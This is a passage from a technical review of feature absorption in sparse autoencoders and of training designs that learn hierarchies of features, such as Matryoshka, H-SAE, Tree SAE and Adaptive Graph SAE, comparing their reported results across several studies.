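Coverage can find a parent feature only if it fires on its children's tokens, and absorption removes this overlap. Training favours a "red" feature that includes the colour component, because reconstructing a red token then takes a total activation of 1.41 instead of 2, and an L0 of 1 instead of 2. The "colour" feature then stops firing on red things, so its coverage of "red" drops from 1 to 0, even though the underlying model has not changed.

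Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, introduced the term and proved that this pressure acts gradually. In their proof, the child's decoder direction takes on a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, and the parent's encoder subtracts the same share when the child is present. The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. If all decoder directions have length 1, the total activation on a red token is

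$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

where the first term is the activation of "colour" and the second that of "red". The total falls steadily from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption, so every small step towards absorption lowers the L1 penalty. L0 falls only at the end, when "colour" switches off completely.

Experiments on artificial data with four orthogonal features confirmed the effect. When the features fired independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could fire only together with another (the parent), the SAE learned a version of the parent that did not fire when the child was present. A BatchTopK SAE did the same on a slightly larger example, even though it has no L1 penalty.

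Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied. When both true features had a strength of 1, the SAE's parent feature fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the child was absent. It did not fire when the parent's true strength fell to 0.75. The coverage of a partly absorbed pair therefore depends on how strong an activation must be to count.

### Measuring absorption in language models

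Measuring absorption in a real model requires a concept whose presence is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's activations) and looked for SAE features that also detected that letter.

In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's value. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

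Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This shows that the model's answer depended on the absorbed component, not on the rest of the feature.

To count such cases, they first find the main SAE features for a letter. There may be several, for example one for capital L and one for lowercase l. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these features. For each word, they estimate how much every active SAE feature contributes to the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed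 words divided by the number that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) draws the same conclusion about sparsity from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs.

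The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out parents that still fire weakly and cases where several features absorb the parent together. The method also cannot measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, and changing the original word has little effect. Spelling is also an unusual hierarchy, since the meaning of "short" has nothing to do with the letter S. The argument from the training loss applies equally to colours, but these experiments do not show how often a "colour" feature fails to fire on colour words.

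### What later work found

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats each feature as the set of inputs that activate it. One feature lies below another if its set is contained in the other's. By this standard, an absorbing feature can never lie below its parent, because it fires on inputs where the parent does not. Strict containment is therefore the wrong criterion for finding hierarchies in a trained SAE. A coverage threshold below 1 can still find a parent that fails to fire on a few of the child's inputs.

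Another 2026 study uses the word "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which the children disappear and only the parent remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this is cheaper. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are active at once. Each has a component of length $\alpha$ in addition to the shared direction, and each active feature adds a cost of $\lambda$ to the loss. Separate child features cost $k\lambda$ and reconstruct the activation exactly. The parent alone costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is the cheaper choice when

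$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

If colours exclude each other, $k$ is 1 and the parent alone never gives a lower loss. The formula therefore applies only to families whose members fire together, such as several topics in one abstract.

The same study tests whether real word families have a detectable effect on the decoder directions of SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model. For each family, the researchers measured how much better the dictionary matched the parent's direction than those of its children. On families held out for testing, this gap followed the order predicted by the theory, with correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. Families with randomly chosen children did not show this pattern, though these controls did not jointly match the real families in properties such as word frequency. The researchers chose this measure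 only after finding that their preregistered measure depended mainly on family size.

In the steering experiment, adding the parent feature's direction at layer 6 raised the model's score for the parent category, but adding a child feature's direction raised it by the same amount. This limits what one can conclude about individual parent features, because the dictionary may contain a direction shared by the family without any one feature being its parent.

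Absorption might help to recover hierarchies. Chanin and colleagues point out that it has opposite effects on an SAE's encoder and decoder. For example, the encoder for "colour" contains a negative "red" component, while the decoder for "red" contains a positive "colour" component. A search for this asymmetry could find parent features that don't activate on their children's tokens. They propose this only as future work and note that the asymmetry may have other causes.

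### Parents that cover unrelated features

A feature can cover another perfectly without sharing its meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) describes a feature of GPT-2 small that fired on 20% of tokens but had no recognisable meaning. Its decoder direction was close to the first principal component of the activations. By chance it should have covered 20% of any other feature's activations, but it covered most of the rarer, interpretable features perfectly. Correcting for the base rate would therefore not remove these false pairs. Some of them may come from the dictionary's design, because a Tree SAE lets a feature fire only when its assigned parent does.

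Rarer parents can have false children too. One feature fired mainly on time words, such as "today" and "morning", and had three children according to coverage. Two were narrower time features, including one for "Monday". The third was a false child that fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time feature was also weakly active. Cao and colleagues found a similar false child, with a coverage of about 0.98, in a Matryoshka SAE, which does not force children to follow their parents.

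Ignoring weak activations of the parent would remove the political feature, but it would also remove true pairs under partial absorption, such as the one whose artificial parent fired at 0.22. A comparison of four versions of the coverage measure suggests that this loss matters. The version that recorded only whether each feature was on or off found the most valid pairs. The version that did worst used activation strengths, scaled by their maximum to reduce the influence of weak activations.

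Cao and colleagues instead add a second condition, the reconstruction score. It asks whether both features help to rebuild the child's concept:

$$S=\min\big(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\;d_c^*\cdot d_p\big)$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and $d_c^*$ is the direction of the child's concept in the model's own activations. All three have length 1. If the concept "red" is an equal mixture of the orthogonal decoder directions for "colour" and "red", both dot products and the score are 0.71. An unrelated parent at right angles to the concept has a score of 0.

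The cosine similarity between the two decoder directions cannot distinguish the true parent from the unrelated one, since it is 0 for both. In practice, pairs with perfect coverage also had nearly orthogonal decoder directions, with an absolute cosine of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE.

The true direction $d_c^*$ is unknown, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child fires from all others. A pair passes their test if both of its features are among the five whose decoder directions align best with the probe. The political feature's probe correlated much less with the time feature than the two true children's probes did. The dense feature ranked far down the list for all ten children they checked. In TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also passed more often, so the two conditions usually agree.

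The probe is a weak point of the method because it can miss the parent feature. A classifier needs only the "red" component to separate red tokens from all others, since tokens of other colours also contain the "colour" component. An ideal probe could therefore give no weight to "colour", and the true parent would score 0. The probes for the time features did retain the parent's direction, but other probes may not. The difference between the average activation on red tokens and the average on all tokens would be a safer estimate, since it contains both components.

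### Using both conditions

The reconstruction score alone is not enough to identify a parent. One feature in the same dictionary fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes. Its decoder direction was the second-closest match to the probe for "Monday", while the true time parent ranked third. Coverage rules out the prefix feature, because it is not always active when the "Monday" feature is. The table shows what each combination of results suggests.

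| Coverage, relative to chance | Reconstruction score | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Parent and child | Time words and "Monday" |
| High | Low | A dense parent, or one that fires weakly on unrelated tokens | Time words and political words |
| Low | High | An absorbed parent, or a resemblance in spelling | "Starts with S" and "short"; the prefix "Mon" and "Monday" |
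| Low | Low | No relation | "Red" and "Tuesday" |

Cao and colleagues accept only pairs that meet both conditions, which excludes fully absorbed parents. If "red" has absorbed "colour", the decoder direction of "red" matches the concept exactly and still has a product of 0.71 with that of "colour". The reconstruction score therefore stays at 0.71, while coverage is 0. Researchers should examine pairs with a high score and low coverage before rejecting them. One check is to train a smaller, less sparse SAE, in which absorption should be rarer. If "colour" covers "red" there, absorption probably explains the low coverage in the original dictionary.

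Absorption also makes it harder to find mutually exclusive siblings. The Ising couplings can link "red" to "blue" because the model predicts that the two will sometimes fire together when "colour" is active. If "colour" is inactive on red and blue tokens, the model no longer predicts this, and the link may disappear. "Colour" and "red" then exclude each other, so the parent looks like another sibling. Counting within passages about paint, chosen without using the SAE, restores a context in which "red" and "blue" could be expected to fire together.

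## Training dictionaries that learn trees and graphs of features

Absorption can hide a parent feature from any search of a finished dictionary, because "colour" no longer fires on the tokens that a search would check. Several research groups have therefore changed the training. Some designs just keep general features active, while others also record which feature is the parent of which.

### Nested dictionaries

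The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts its features in a fixed order and trains several reconstructions at once. The first few features must rebuild the activation vector on their own, then a longer list that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. If these lists, called prefixes, have lengths $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_L$, the loss is

$$L(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\lVert x-b_d-\sum_{i\le m_l} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2$$

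In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested a version with prefixes of 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144 features. A prefix of 96 is too small to hold a separate feature for every colour, so it does better with general features such as "colour".

The nested loss discourages full absorption. Suppose again that a red token is the sum of a "colour" vector and a "red" vector, both of length 1 and at right angles, and that only "colour" is in the first prefix. If both features fire, the first prefix leaves a squared error of 1 and the full dictionary leaves none. If "red" has absorbed "colour", the first prefix leaves an error of 2. With an L1 penalty, absorption reduces total activation by 0.59, so it lowers the loss only if the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

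Partial absorption adds much less error. If "red" takes over a small share $\delta$ of the colour direction, the error of the first prefix grows by only $\delta^2$, while the penalty falls by about $\lambda\delta$. A little absorption therefore always lowers the loss, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is lowest at a $\delta$ of about 0.05. When "red" fires more strongly, it then supplies more of the colour direction, so "colour" fires more weakly. Grandien and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption. They also found it in TopK designs, which have no L1 penalty, so this calculation cannot fully explain it.

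A second kind of Matryoshka SAE, by Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary. The same dictionary must rebuild the activation from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. The version that Grandien and colleagues tested has eight such levels, the last of which uses all 6,144 features, and the sparsest level has the largest weight in the loss.

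Neither kind records a feature's parents, so a researcher still has to find them after training. The evidence that nested dictionaries reduce absorption is fairly good, because it includes tests by researchers promoting rival designs. Cao and colleagues found less absorption and splitting in nested dictionaries than in a TopK SAE at every sparsity level they tried on GPT-2 small. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, measured an absorption score of 12.7 for a nested dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 51.4 for a standard SAE with the same L0.

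### A small dictionary behind each general feature

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the parent–child relation into the network. They follow the theory of Park and colleagues, in which "red" is the sum of a "colour" vector and a step from "colour" to "red". In their H-SAE, each top-level feature has an expert, a small SAE of its own that describes the step. Only the experts of the $k$ most active top-level features run:

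$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\Big(z_j\,d_j+U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\,x)\Big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of top-level feature $j$. $V_j$ projects the activation vector into the expert's four- or eight-dimensional space, and $U_j$ maps the result back. Each expert has 16 or 64 child features and keeps only the most active one, so if "red" and "blue" are children of the same "colour" feature, they can never fire together.

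The loss has four terms:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+0.1\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_{\text{top}}\rVert_2^2+0.1\,L_{\text{ortho}}+0.001\,L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The second term is the error that remains when only the top-level features contribute. Without it, these features could end up only turning their experts on or off. $L_{\text{ortho}}$ discourages the encoder of one top-level feature from responding to the decoder direction of another, and $L_{\text{sparse}}$ is an L1 penalty. The researchers do not think either of the last two terms is crucial.

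The children add little computation, even though a dictionary with about 16,000 top-level features and 16 children each has some 262,000 children. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per token, while the 32 active experts together need about 0.6 million.

Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from Wikipedia text. It reconstructed them better than a standard TopK SAE, and with 64 children per expert it matched a standard SAE that took four times the computation. It also showed less absorption of first letters. They also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token in each language. On a scale from 0 (the same eight features) to 16 (none in common), the average difference between English and French fell from 9.8 to 8.4 with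 the H-SAE, so more than half of the features still differed.

Some of the learned families fit the rule of one child at a time. For example, a feature for question words has the children "what", "where" and "who". Other families do not fit it. A feature for airports has one child for airports in the United States and another for airport size, and a sentence about a large American airport concerns both. The H-SAE architecture imposes exclusion between siblings, so that exclusion is not evidence about the language model.

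The rule also makes an expert select a child whenever the parent is active, even if no child fits. When the researchers applied the H-SAE to the vectors that Gemma uses to score next tokens, most of the selected children were only weakly active, so a child's activation strength matters more than whether it is on.

### Features picked one at a time

The encoder of a matching-pursuit SAE is a loop that starts with $r_0$, the activation vector minus a learned offset. Each step picks one feature and updates the remainder $r_t$:

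$$j=\arg\max_i\; d_i\cdot r_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-(d_j\cdot r_t)\,d_j$$

The reconstruction is the sum of the contributions after a fixed number of steps, and training makes its error small. Each step lowers the squared error by $(d_j\cdot r_t)^2$, so extra steps never increase it. A researcher can therefore change the number of steps after training, whereas a TopK SAE often gets worse when $k$ changes.

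The design suits a hierarchy in which parent and child features are at right angles but siblings may overlap. After "colour" is chosen, for example, the next feature must describe something else, such as what makes the colour red. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that on artificial trees, only this design preserved both the similarities within a level and the separation between levels.

The selection rule does not prevent absorption, however. Suppose the dictionary contains "colour", "red" and a merged direction halfway between them. On the red token above, their inner products with the activation vector are 1, 1 and 1.41. The loop picks the merged feature first, which leaves no residual for the other two. Cao and colleagues found that the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than any other design they tested, but it did worse than a plain TopK SAE on absorption and splitting,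 and its features were harder to interpret.

### Forests and trees with assigned parents

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train several SAEs together, one for each level of a hierarchy, and learn links between their features. Grandien and colleagues describe the method as combining structural constraints with perturbations of features. The result is a forest of separate trees, in which each feature has at most one parent. The design, HSAE, is easily confused with the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues. In tests by Shen and colleagues, HSAE's links were more reliable than those of every other design except Shen and colleagues' own.

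The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues has a single dictionary divided into two or four layers. Every feature has an assigned parent in an earlier layer, or hangs from an imaginary root that is always on. A gate sets a child to zero whenever its parent is off:

$$f^*_c(x)=\begin{cases}f_c(x)&\text{if }f^*_p(x)>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every assigned pair therefore has an activation coverage of exactly 1. But the gate alone would not stop an unrelated feature from becoming the parent, so the training loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

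Cao and colleagues show why this helps. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the two dot products in the reconstruction score, for the parent and the child. If the two decoder directions are at right angles, the lowest possible losses are

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=1-S_p^2-S_c^2,\qquad L_{\text{layered}}=2-2S_p^2-S_c^2$$

When a child represents its concept alone, under an unrelated parent ($S_p=0$, $S_c=1$), the ordinary loss is 0 but the layered loss is 1. When parent and child contribute equally ($S_p^2=S_c^2=\tfrac12$), the ordinary loss is still 0 and the layered loss falls to 0.5. The layered loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the parent represents the child's concept by itself. The layered loss would therefore not push a parent with only one child to be more general than that child. It would push a "colour" feature towards what its children share only if the feature had several different children.

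A fixed tree also gives little training to the children of a parent that rarely fires, so they may die. The Tree SAE therefore reassigns dead children during training, at first every 3,000 steps. Each parent has a capacity $C_p$, the total loss on the tokens where it was active. The procedure chooses the number of children $k_p$ for each parent so that the smallest value of $C_p/k_p$ is as large as possible. For example, if "colour", "weekday" and "fabric" have capacities of 12, 6 and 3, seven children are best divided four, two and one. Only features that have been silent for more than 10 million tokens move, so children that still fire keep their parents.

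In one run, 8% of the features in the third layer were dead without reassignment, and almost none were dead with it. Even so, the paper lists a high number of dead features as a limitation of its design.

On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better. It also had the largest share of parent–child pairs that met the paper's two conditions, coverage and a good reconstruction score. The gate guarantees coverage, so only the reconstruction score really tests these pairs.

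The Tree SAE has no rule against siblings firing together. Cao and colleagues report that they do so less than 3% of the time, and conclude that the children cover different cases of their parent. It is unclear how this rate compares with chance. In the sparsest two-layer version, 26 of 6,144 parents and 6 of 18,432 children are active on an average token. Each parent has three children, so a child fires on about 8% of its parent's activations. If siblings fired independently of each other, two of them would fire together on about 0.6% of their parent's activations, and on about 8% of the activations of either sibling. A rate of 3% would therefore be above chance if it is a share of the parent's activations, but below chance if it is a share of a sibling's.

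### Features with several parents

A tree cannot place "red wine" under both "red" and "drinks". Adding extra links one at a time after training isn't a safe remedy, because very common features cover almost everything. Shen and colleagues instead test a complete set of parents at once. Their Adaptive Graph SAE accepts a set of parents $P$ for a child $c$ only if it meets four conditions:

- All the parents are active together on a large enough share of the child's activations.
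- Their combined contribution resembles the child's. The measure is the support score below, an average over tokens on which the child fires:

$$S_{\text{rep}}(c,P)=1-\frac{E\,\lVert z_c d_c-\sum_{p\in P}z_p d_p\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert z_c d_c\rVert^2}$$

- This score beats that of every smaller set within $P$, and that of every other candidate set of the same size, by a fixed margin. The empty set has a score of 0.
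- Adding the child to its parents reduces the reconstruction error by a minimum amount, so the child isn't just a copy of them.

Suppose the contribution of "red wine" has three parts of length 1 at right angles: one along "red", one along "drinks" and one of its own. If both parents fire with strength 1, together they leave an error of 1 out of 3, for a score of 0.67. Either parent alone scores 0.33, so the pair fits better. The third part is what "red wine" adds beyond its parents.

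The support score can reject a true parent when the hierarchy is clean. Suppose the decoder direction for "red" contains only the step from "colour" to "red", at right angles to the direction for "colour". If both features fire equally strongly, the score is −1 and the test rejects "colour" as the parent. The test can accept only children whose decoder directions still contain part of their parents' directions, and absorption produces the same overlap.

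The accepted relations form a graph without loops, and the graph then guides training. The loss adds a smooth version of the four conditions to the reconstruction error. A further step splits each child's direction into the parts that point along its parents and a remainder $r_c$:

$$d_c=\sum_{p\in P}\delta_{cp}\,d_p+r_c$$

It then moves the parents' parts back to the parents, so that "colour" fires more strongly on red tokens while the reconstruction stays the same. Next, it adds new features where errors persist and tests all parent sets again. The graph settled down, with the change per cycle falling from 18.2% in the second cycle to 3.1% in the fifth, even though the realignment might be expected to destroy the resemblance on which the support score depends.

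In an artificial test with 24 features, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The Adaptive Graph SAE found all 24 features and recovered every parent set. A standard SAE also found all the features, but it cannot record parents. The Tree SAE and the forest of Luo and colleagues each recovered the parent of only two of the eight single-parent features, and neither can assign two parents to a feature.

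On Gemma 2 2B, the final dictionary had 30,720 features. About 65% had no relations to other features, 12% had children but no parents, 18% had one parent and 5% had several. Of the features with any parent, 24% had more than one. One example is a feature for appellants in court cases, whose three parents respond to appeals courts, to the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in a lawsuit. The child was active on 484 tokens and all three parents were active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. Shen and colleagues chose this example because it is easy to read.

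The graphs that Grandien and colleagues built from image models also contain more links than a forest allows. For a standard TopK SAE, about 1,960 features lie below the top level and have 3,011 links to parents, an average of 1.5 each. For the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, the average is 2.1. Some of these parents are probably false, because coverage was the only test for a link. The share of features with several parents depends heavily on the test used, but a design that allows only one parent will probably lose some real relations.

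### Which designs make siblings exclusive

Only the H-SAE prevents sibling features from firing together. The other methods have no loss term for siblings, although a limit on the number of active features can still make similar ones compete.

| Design | Parents of a feature | Can siblings fire together? |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE, both kinds | Not recorded | Yes |
| H-SAE | Exactly one for each child | No, an expert keeps one child |
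| Matching-pursuit SAE | Not recorded | Yes, but near-duplicates rarely do |
| Forest of Luo and colleagues | At most one | Yes, the one-parent rule does not prevent it |
| Tree SAE | At most one | Yes, though it happens rarely |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | None, one or several | Yes |

The difference matters for mixed colours. If the model represents purple as red plus blue, an H-SAE must either choose one of them or learn a separate "purple" child. A design without that restriction can use both. Block dictionaries go further and switch on related directions as one unit.

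### Requirements for a meaningful hierarchy

Until 2026, each research group judged its hierarchies by its own measures and a few appealing examples. Grandien and colleagues proposed seven common requirements, with a metric for each. They work with images, so the pictures that activate a feature show its meaning. In the table, an embedding is the vector an image model uses to summarise a picture.

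| Requirement | Metric |
|---|---|
| A feature has a recognisable meaning | Monosemanticity: average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by activation |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of pairs in which the child has the higher monosemanticity |
| Siblings resemble each other | Average cosine between the embeddings of their top images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Activation coverage |
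| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of joint activations on which this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's activations with at least one active child |
| Parent and child grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child |

The fourth requirement fails under ordinary (hard) absorption, where the parent switches off. The fifth and the last are meant to detect soft absorption, where the parent stays on but weakens. These two requirements hold only on average, even in a good hierarchy. A picture may clearly show an egg without showing whether it came from a chicken, so the "egg" feature can reasonably be stronger than its parent "chicken".

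The researchers checked the metrics for meaning and structure on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs with a known hierarchy of classes. The child was more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. These results support using monosemanticity to measure how specific a feature is, at least for images.

They then trained six SAE designs on three image encoders: CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions; DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model for text and images. The SAEs received one vector per image from CLIP and DINOv2, and one per image patch from Gemma-4 E2B. The designs were a standard TopK SAE, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE, the H-SAE and the EWG-SAE, which divides its features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. Each had about 6,144 features, with up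 to 64 active at once.

The H-SAE comes with its own graph. For the others, the researchers linked two features if the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength. They then removed features with very many children, small isolated families, and links that repeated a longer path. The threshold ensures high coverage in these graphs, so a parent with severe hard absorption does not appear in them.

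### How the six designs scored

The table shows the results for CLIP. Sibling overlap is the average Jaccard similarity between siblings.

| Design | Unexplained variance | Features in graph | Links | Features at level 3 or deeper | Sibling overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.110 | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 0.024 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.136 | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary | 0.107 | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 0.023 |
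| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 0.112 | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 0.320 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.061 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| H-SAE | 0.115 | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 0.000 |

The standard TopK SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its features fit into a hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But the strengths of parent and child activations were inconsistent, and an active parent seldom had an active child. The EWG-SAE was not clearly better and was often slightly worse.

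The Matryoshka SAE with a nested dictionary had less absorption, but its features were so general that children were about as likely to be less specific than their parents as more specific. The version with nested sparsity had the best balance. Its children were more specific, its parents usually had an active child, and it was the only design with a substantial third level. In one of its families, roosters, hens and eggs are under chickens, and both chickens and angels are under birds, presumably because angels have wings.

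Part of that depth may come from near-duplicates, since two features that fire on almost the same images will easily pass a coverage test. Around 1,700 features of this SAE had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Children were clearly more specific than their parents only between the first two levels, and the relations became increasingly subtle below that.

Matching pursuit reconstructed CLIP's activations best by a wide margin but produced no hierarchy, because related features rarely fired together. Linking its features by a different similarity measure did produce a graph of 504 features, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On Gemma-4, matching pursuit produced a single family in two of three training runs.

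In the H-SAE, parents and children fired together consistently, as the architecture requires, but the children were mostly incoherent and almost never more specific than their parents. One parent stood for kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to it, and the images that activated one of them had nothing recognisable in common.

The graphs for DINOv2 were smaller, with 833 features for the TopK SAE and 1,976 for nested sparsity, but the ranking of the designs was similar on all three encoders. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how SAEs are trained, not from the models. The encoder still affects what the families mean. In CLIP, a "pool" feature has swimming pools and billiard tables among its children, which makes sense only for a model trained on captions.

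Soft absorption damaged the hierarchies of every design. Parent and child strength were positively correlated on average, but each design had many families in which the parent grew weaker as its children grew stronger. This happened even in the H-SAE, whose parents never switch off. The researchers suggest that the strict sparsity of current SAEs may be the underlying cause, and that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activations could be more useful.

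The comparison covers only images and leaves out the Tree SAE, the forest of Luo and colleagues, and the Adaptive Graph SAE. It also evaluates most designs using a graph built from coverage alone, so a design may contain a better hierarchy than this graph shows.

### Authors' results against tests by others

Results disagree most clearly on the H-SAE. Muchane and colleagues found much better reconstruction than with a standard SAE, while Grandien and colleagues found it slightly to clearly worse on all three encoders. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group held equal. Muchane and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same number of top-level features, so the H-SAE had at least 17 times as many features in total and could use 64 per token instead of 32. Grandien and colleagues gave every design about the same total number of features, which left the H-SAE with only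 361 parents. Their finding that the children are incoherent may therefore not apply to a large H-SAE trained on text, but the evidence for coherent children consists mainly of examples.

Two research groups agree that the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructs very well but does poorly on hierarchies in real models. The evidence that it succeeds with hierarchies comes from its developers' artificial trees and from examples in vision models.

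The Tree SAE ranked first in its own paper's test of parent–child pairs but last in a test by Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues sampled relations from each design and checked whether each relation held on new text, whether the child added something beyond its parents, and whether a language model judged the relation meaningful without being told which design it came from.

| Design | Relations that passed all three checks | Absorption score (lower is better) |
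|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 69.6% | 9.2 |
| Forest of Luo and colleagues | 51.1% | 10.2 |
| Standard SAE, graph added afterwards | 40.6% | 51.4 |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 25.4% | 12.7 |
| Tree SAE | 18.8% | 5.1 |

The best results again come from the paper's own design, the Adaptive Graph SAE, but two of the three checks resemble conditions it was trained to meet. The third, a language model's judgment, is more independent. For relations with a single parent, the language model accepted 77% from the Adaptive Graph SAE, 69% from the standard SAE with an added graph and 57% from the forest. On this check, the standard SAE achieves most of the same success without special training.

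Shen and colleagues discount the Tree SAE's low absorption score because the model had fewer active features, which they think gave it an advantage. But Chanin and colleagues found that sparser SAEs absorb more, so the Tree SAE's result may be better than it looks. The result also shows that low absorption does not guarantee meaningful relations between features.

Shen and colleagues also report that the Adaptive Graph SAE improves steering. Adding its leading feature for a first letter raised the model's score for that letter by 4.8 on average, compared with 4.2 for a standard SAE, and removing the feature also had a larger effect. All the evidence for the Adaptive Graph SAE so far comes from the paper that introduced it.

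### Choosing a design

A standard TopK or BatchTopK SAE with a graph added afterwards is the sensible starting point. It needs no new training if a public dictionary exists, and it did well on meaning in both comparisons. The parent-set test can also be applied to such a dictionary. When Shen and colleagues used the test on a fixed SAE in place of separate links, the share of multi-parent relations that held on new text rose from 35% to 66%.

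If a search fails because the "colour" feature does not activate on colour words, a Matryoshka SAE is the best-supported remedy. Nested sparsity seems preferable for a hierarchy of several levels, although the evidence comes from images and the graph needs checking for near-duplicate siblings. The Tree SAE is an alternative when every active child feature must have an active parent, as long as users check that the pairs are meaningful and count the dead features. Matching pursuit is useful for accurate reconstruction but not for finding parents.

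A concept such as "red wine" needs a design that allows several parents. The Adaptive Graph SAE is the only design here that learns multiple parents during training, but it is the most complicated and nobody has independently tested it yet. Its search also takes a lot of compute. With 30,720 features, each child has about 470 million possible pairs of parents, so any practical search has to start from a short list of candidates, and it cannot find a true parent that is missing from that list.

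The H-SAE is unsuitable for testing whether "red" and "blue" exclude each other, because it forces them to. The same caution applies to coverage in a Tree SAE. A property that the architecture guarantees can make a dictionary easier to use, but only properties that training left free to vary can provide evidence about the model.

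## Training dictionaries whose basic unit is a group

The tree and graph designs still give each feature a single direction, so covering a circle of hues takes several features. The alternative is to make the group the unit of the dictionary. A block of two directions, for example, can span the plane of the hue circle. The block then activates as a whole when a token has a colour, and its two coordinates give the hue.

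### How a block works

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which applies an older statistical idea, group sparsity, to neural activations. Each block $g$ has $b$ decoder directions $d_{gj}$ with one coordinate $z_{gj}$ for each. The reconstruction adds up the blocks in the active set $S$:

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{g\in S}\sum_{j=1}^{b} z_{gj}\,d_{gj}$$

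The strength of a block is its norm, $\lVert z_g\rVert=\sqrt{z_{g1}^2+\dots+z_{gb}^2}$. The simplest version keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero.

This rule follows from a simple model of activations. Suppose each concept occupies its own $b$-dimensional subspace and is present with probability $\pi$. When present, it is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume $V$, and the activation also contains random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable explanation of an activation is then the code that minimises

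$$\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}),\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big)$$

Activating the colour block adds a penalty of $\lambda$, which is larger for rarer concepts but the same for every hue. An L1 penalty on the coordinates would favour tiling the circle of hues with extra directions, because each one lowers the penalty for hues near it. A penalty on the block's norm is the same for every hue on the circle, so extra directions don't lower it.

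A BSF also leaves out the ReLU that an SAE applies to each activation, so its coordinates can be positive or negative. Two directions can therefore cover a whole hue circle centred on zero without the offset an ordinary SAE would need.

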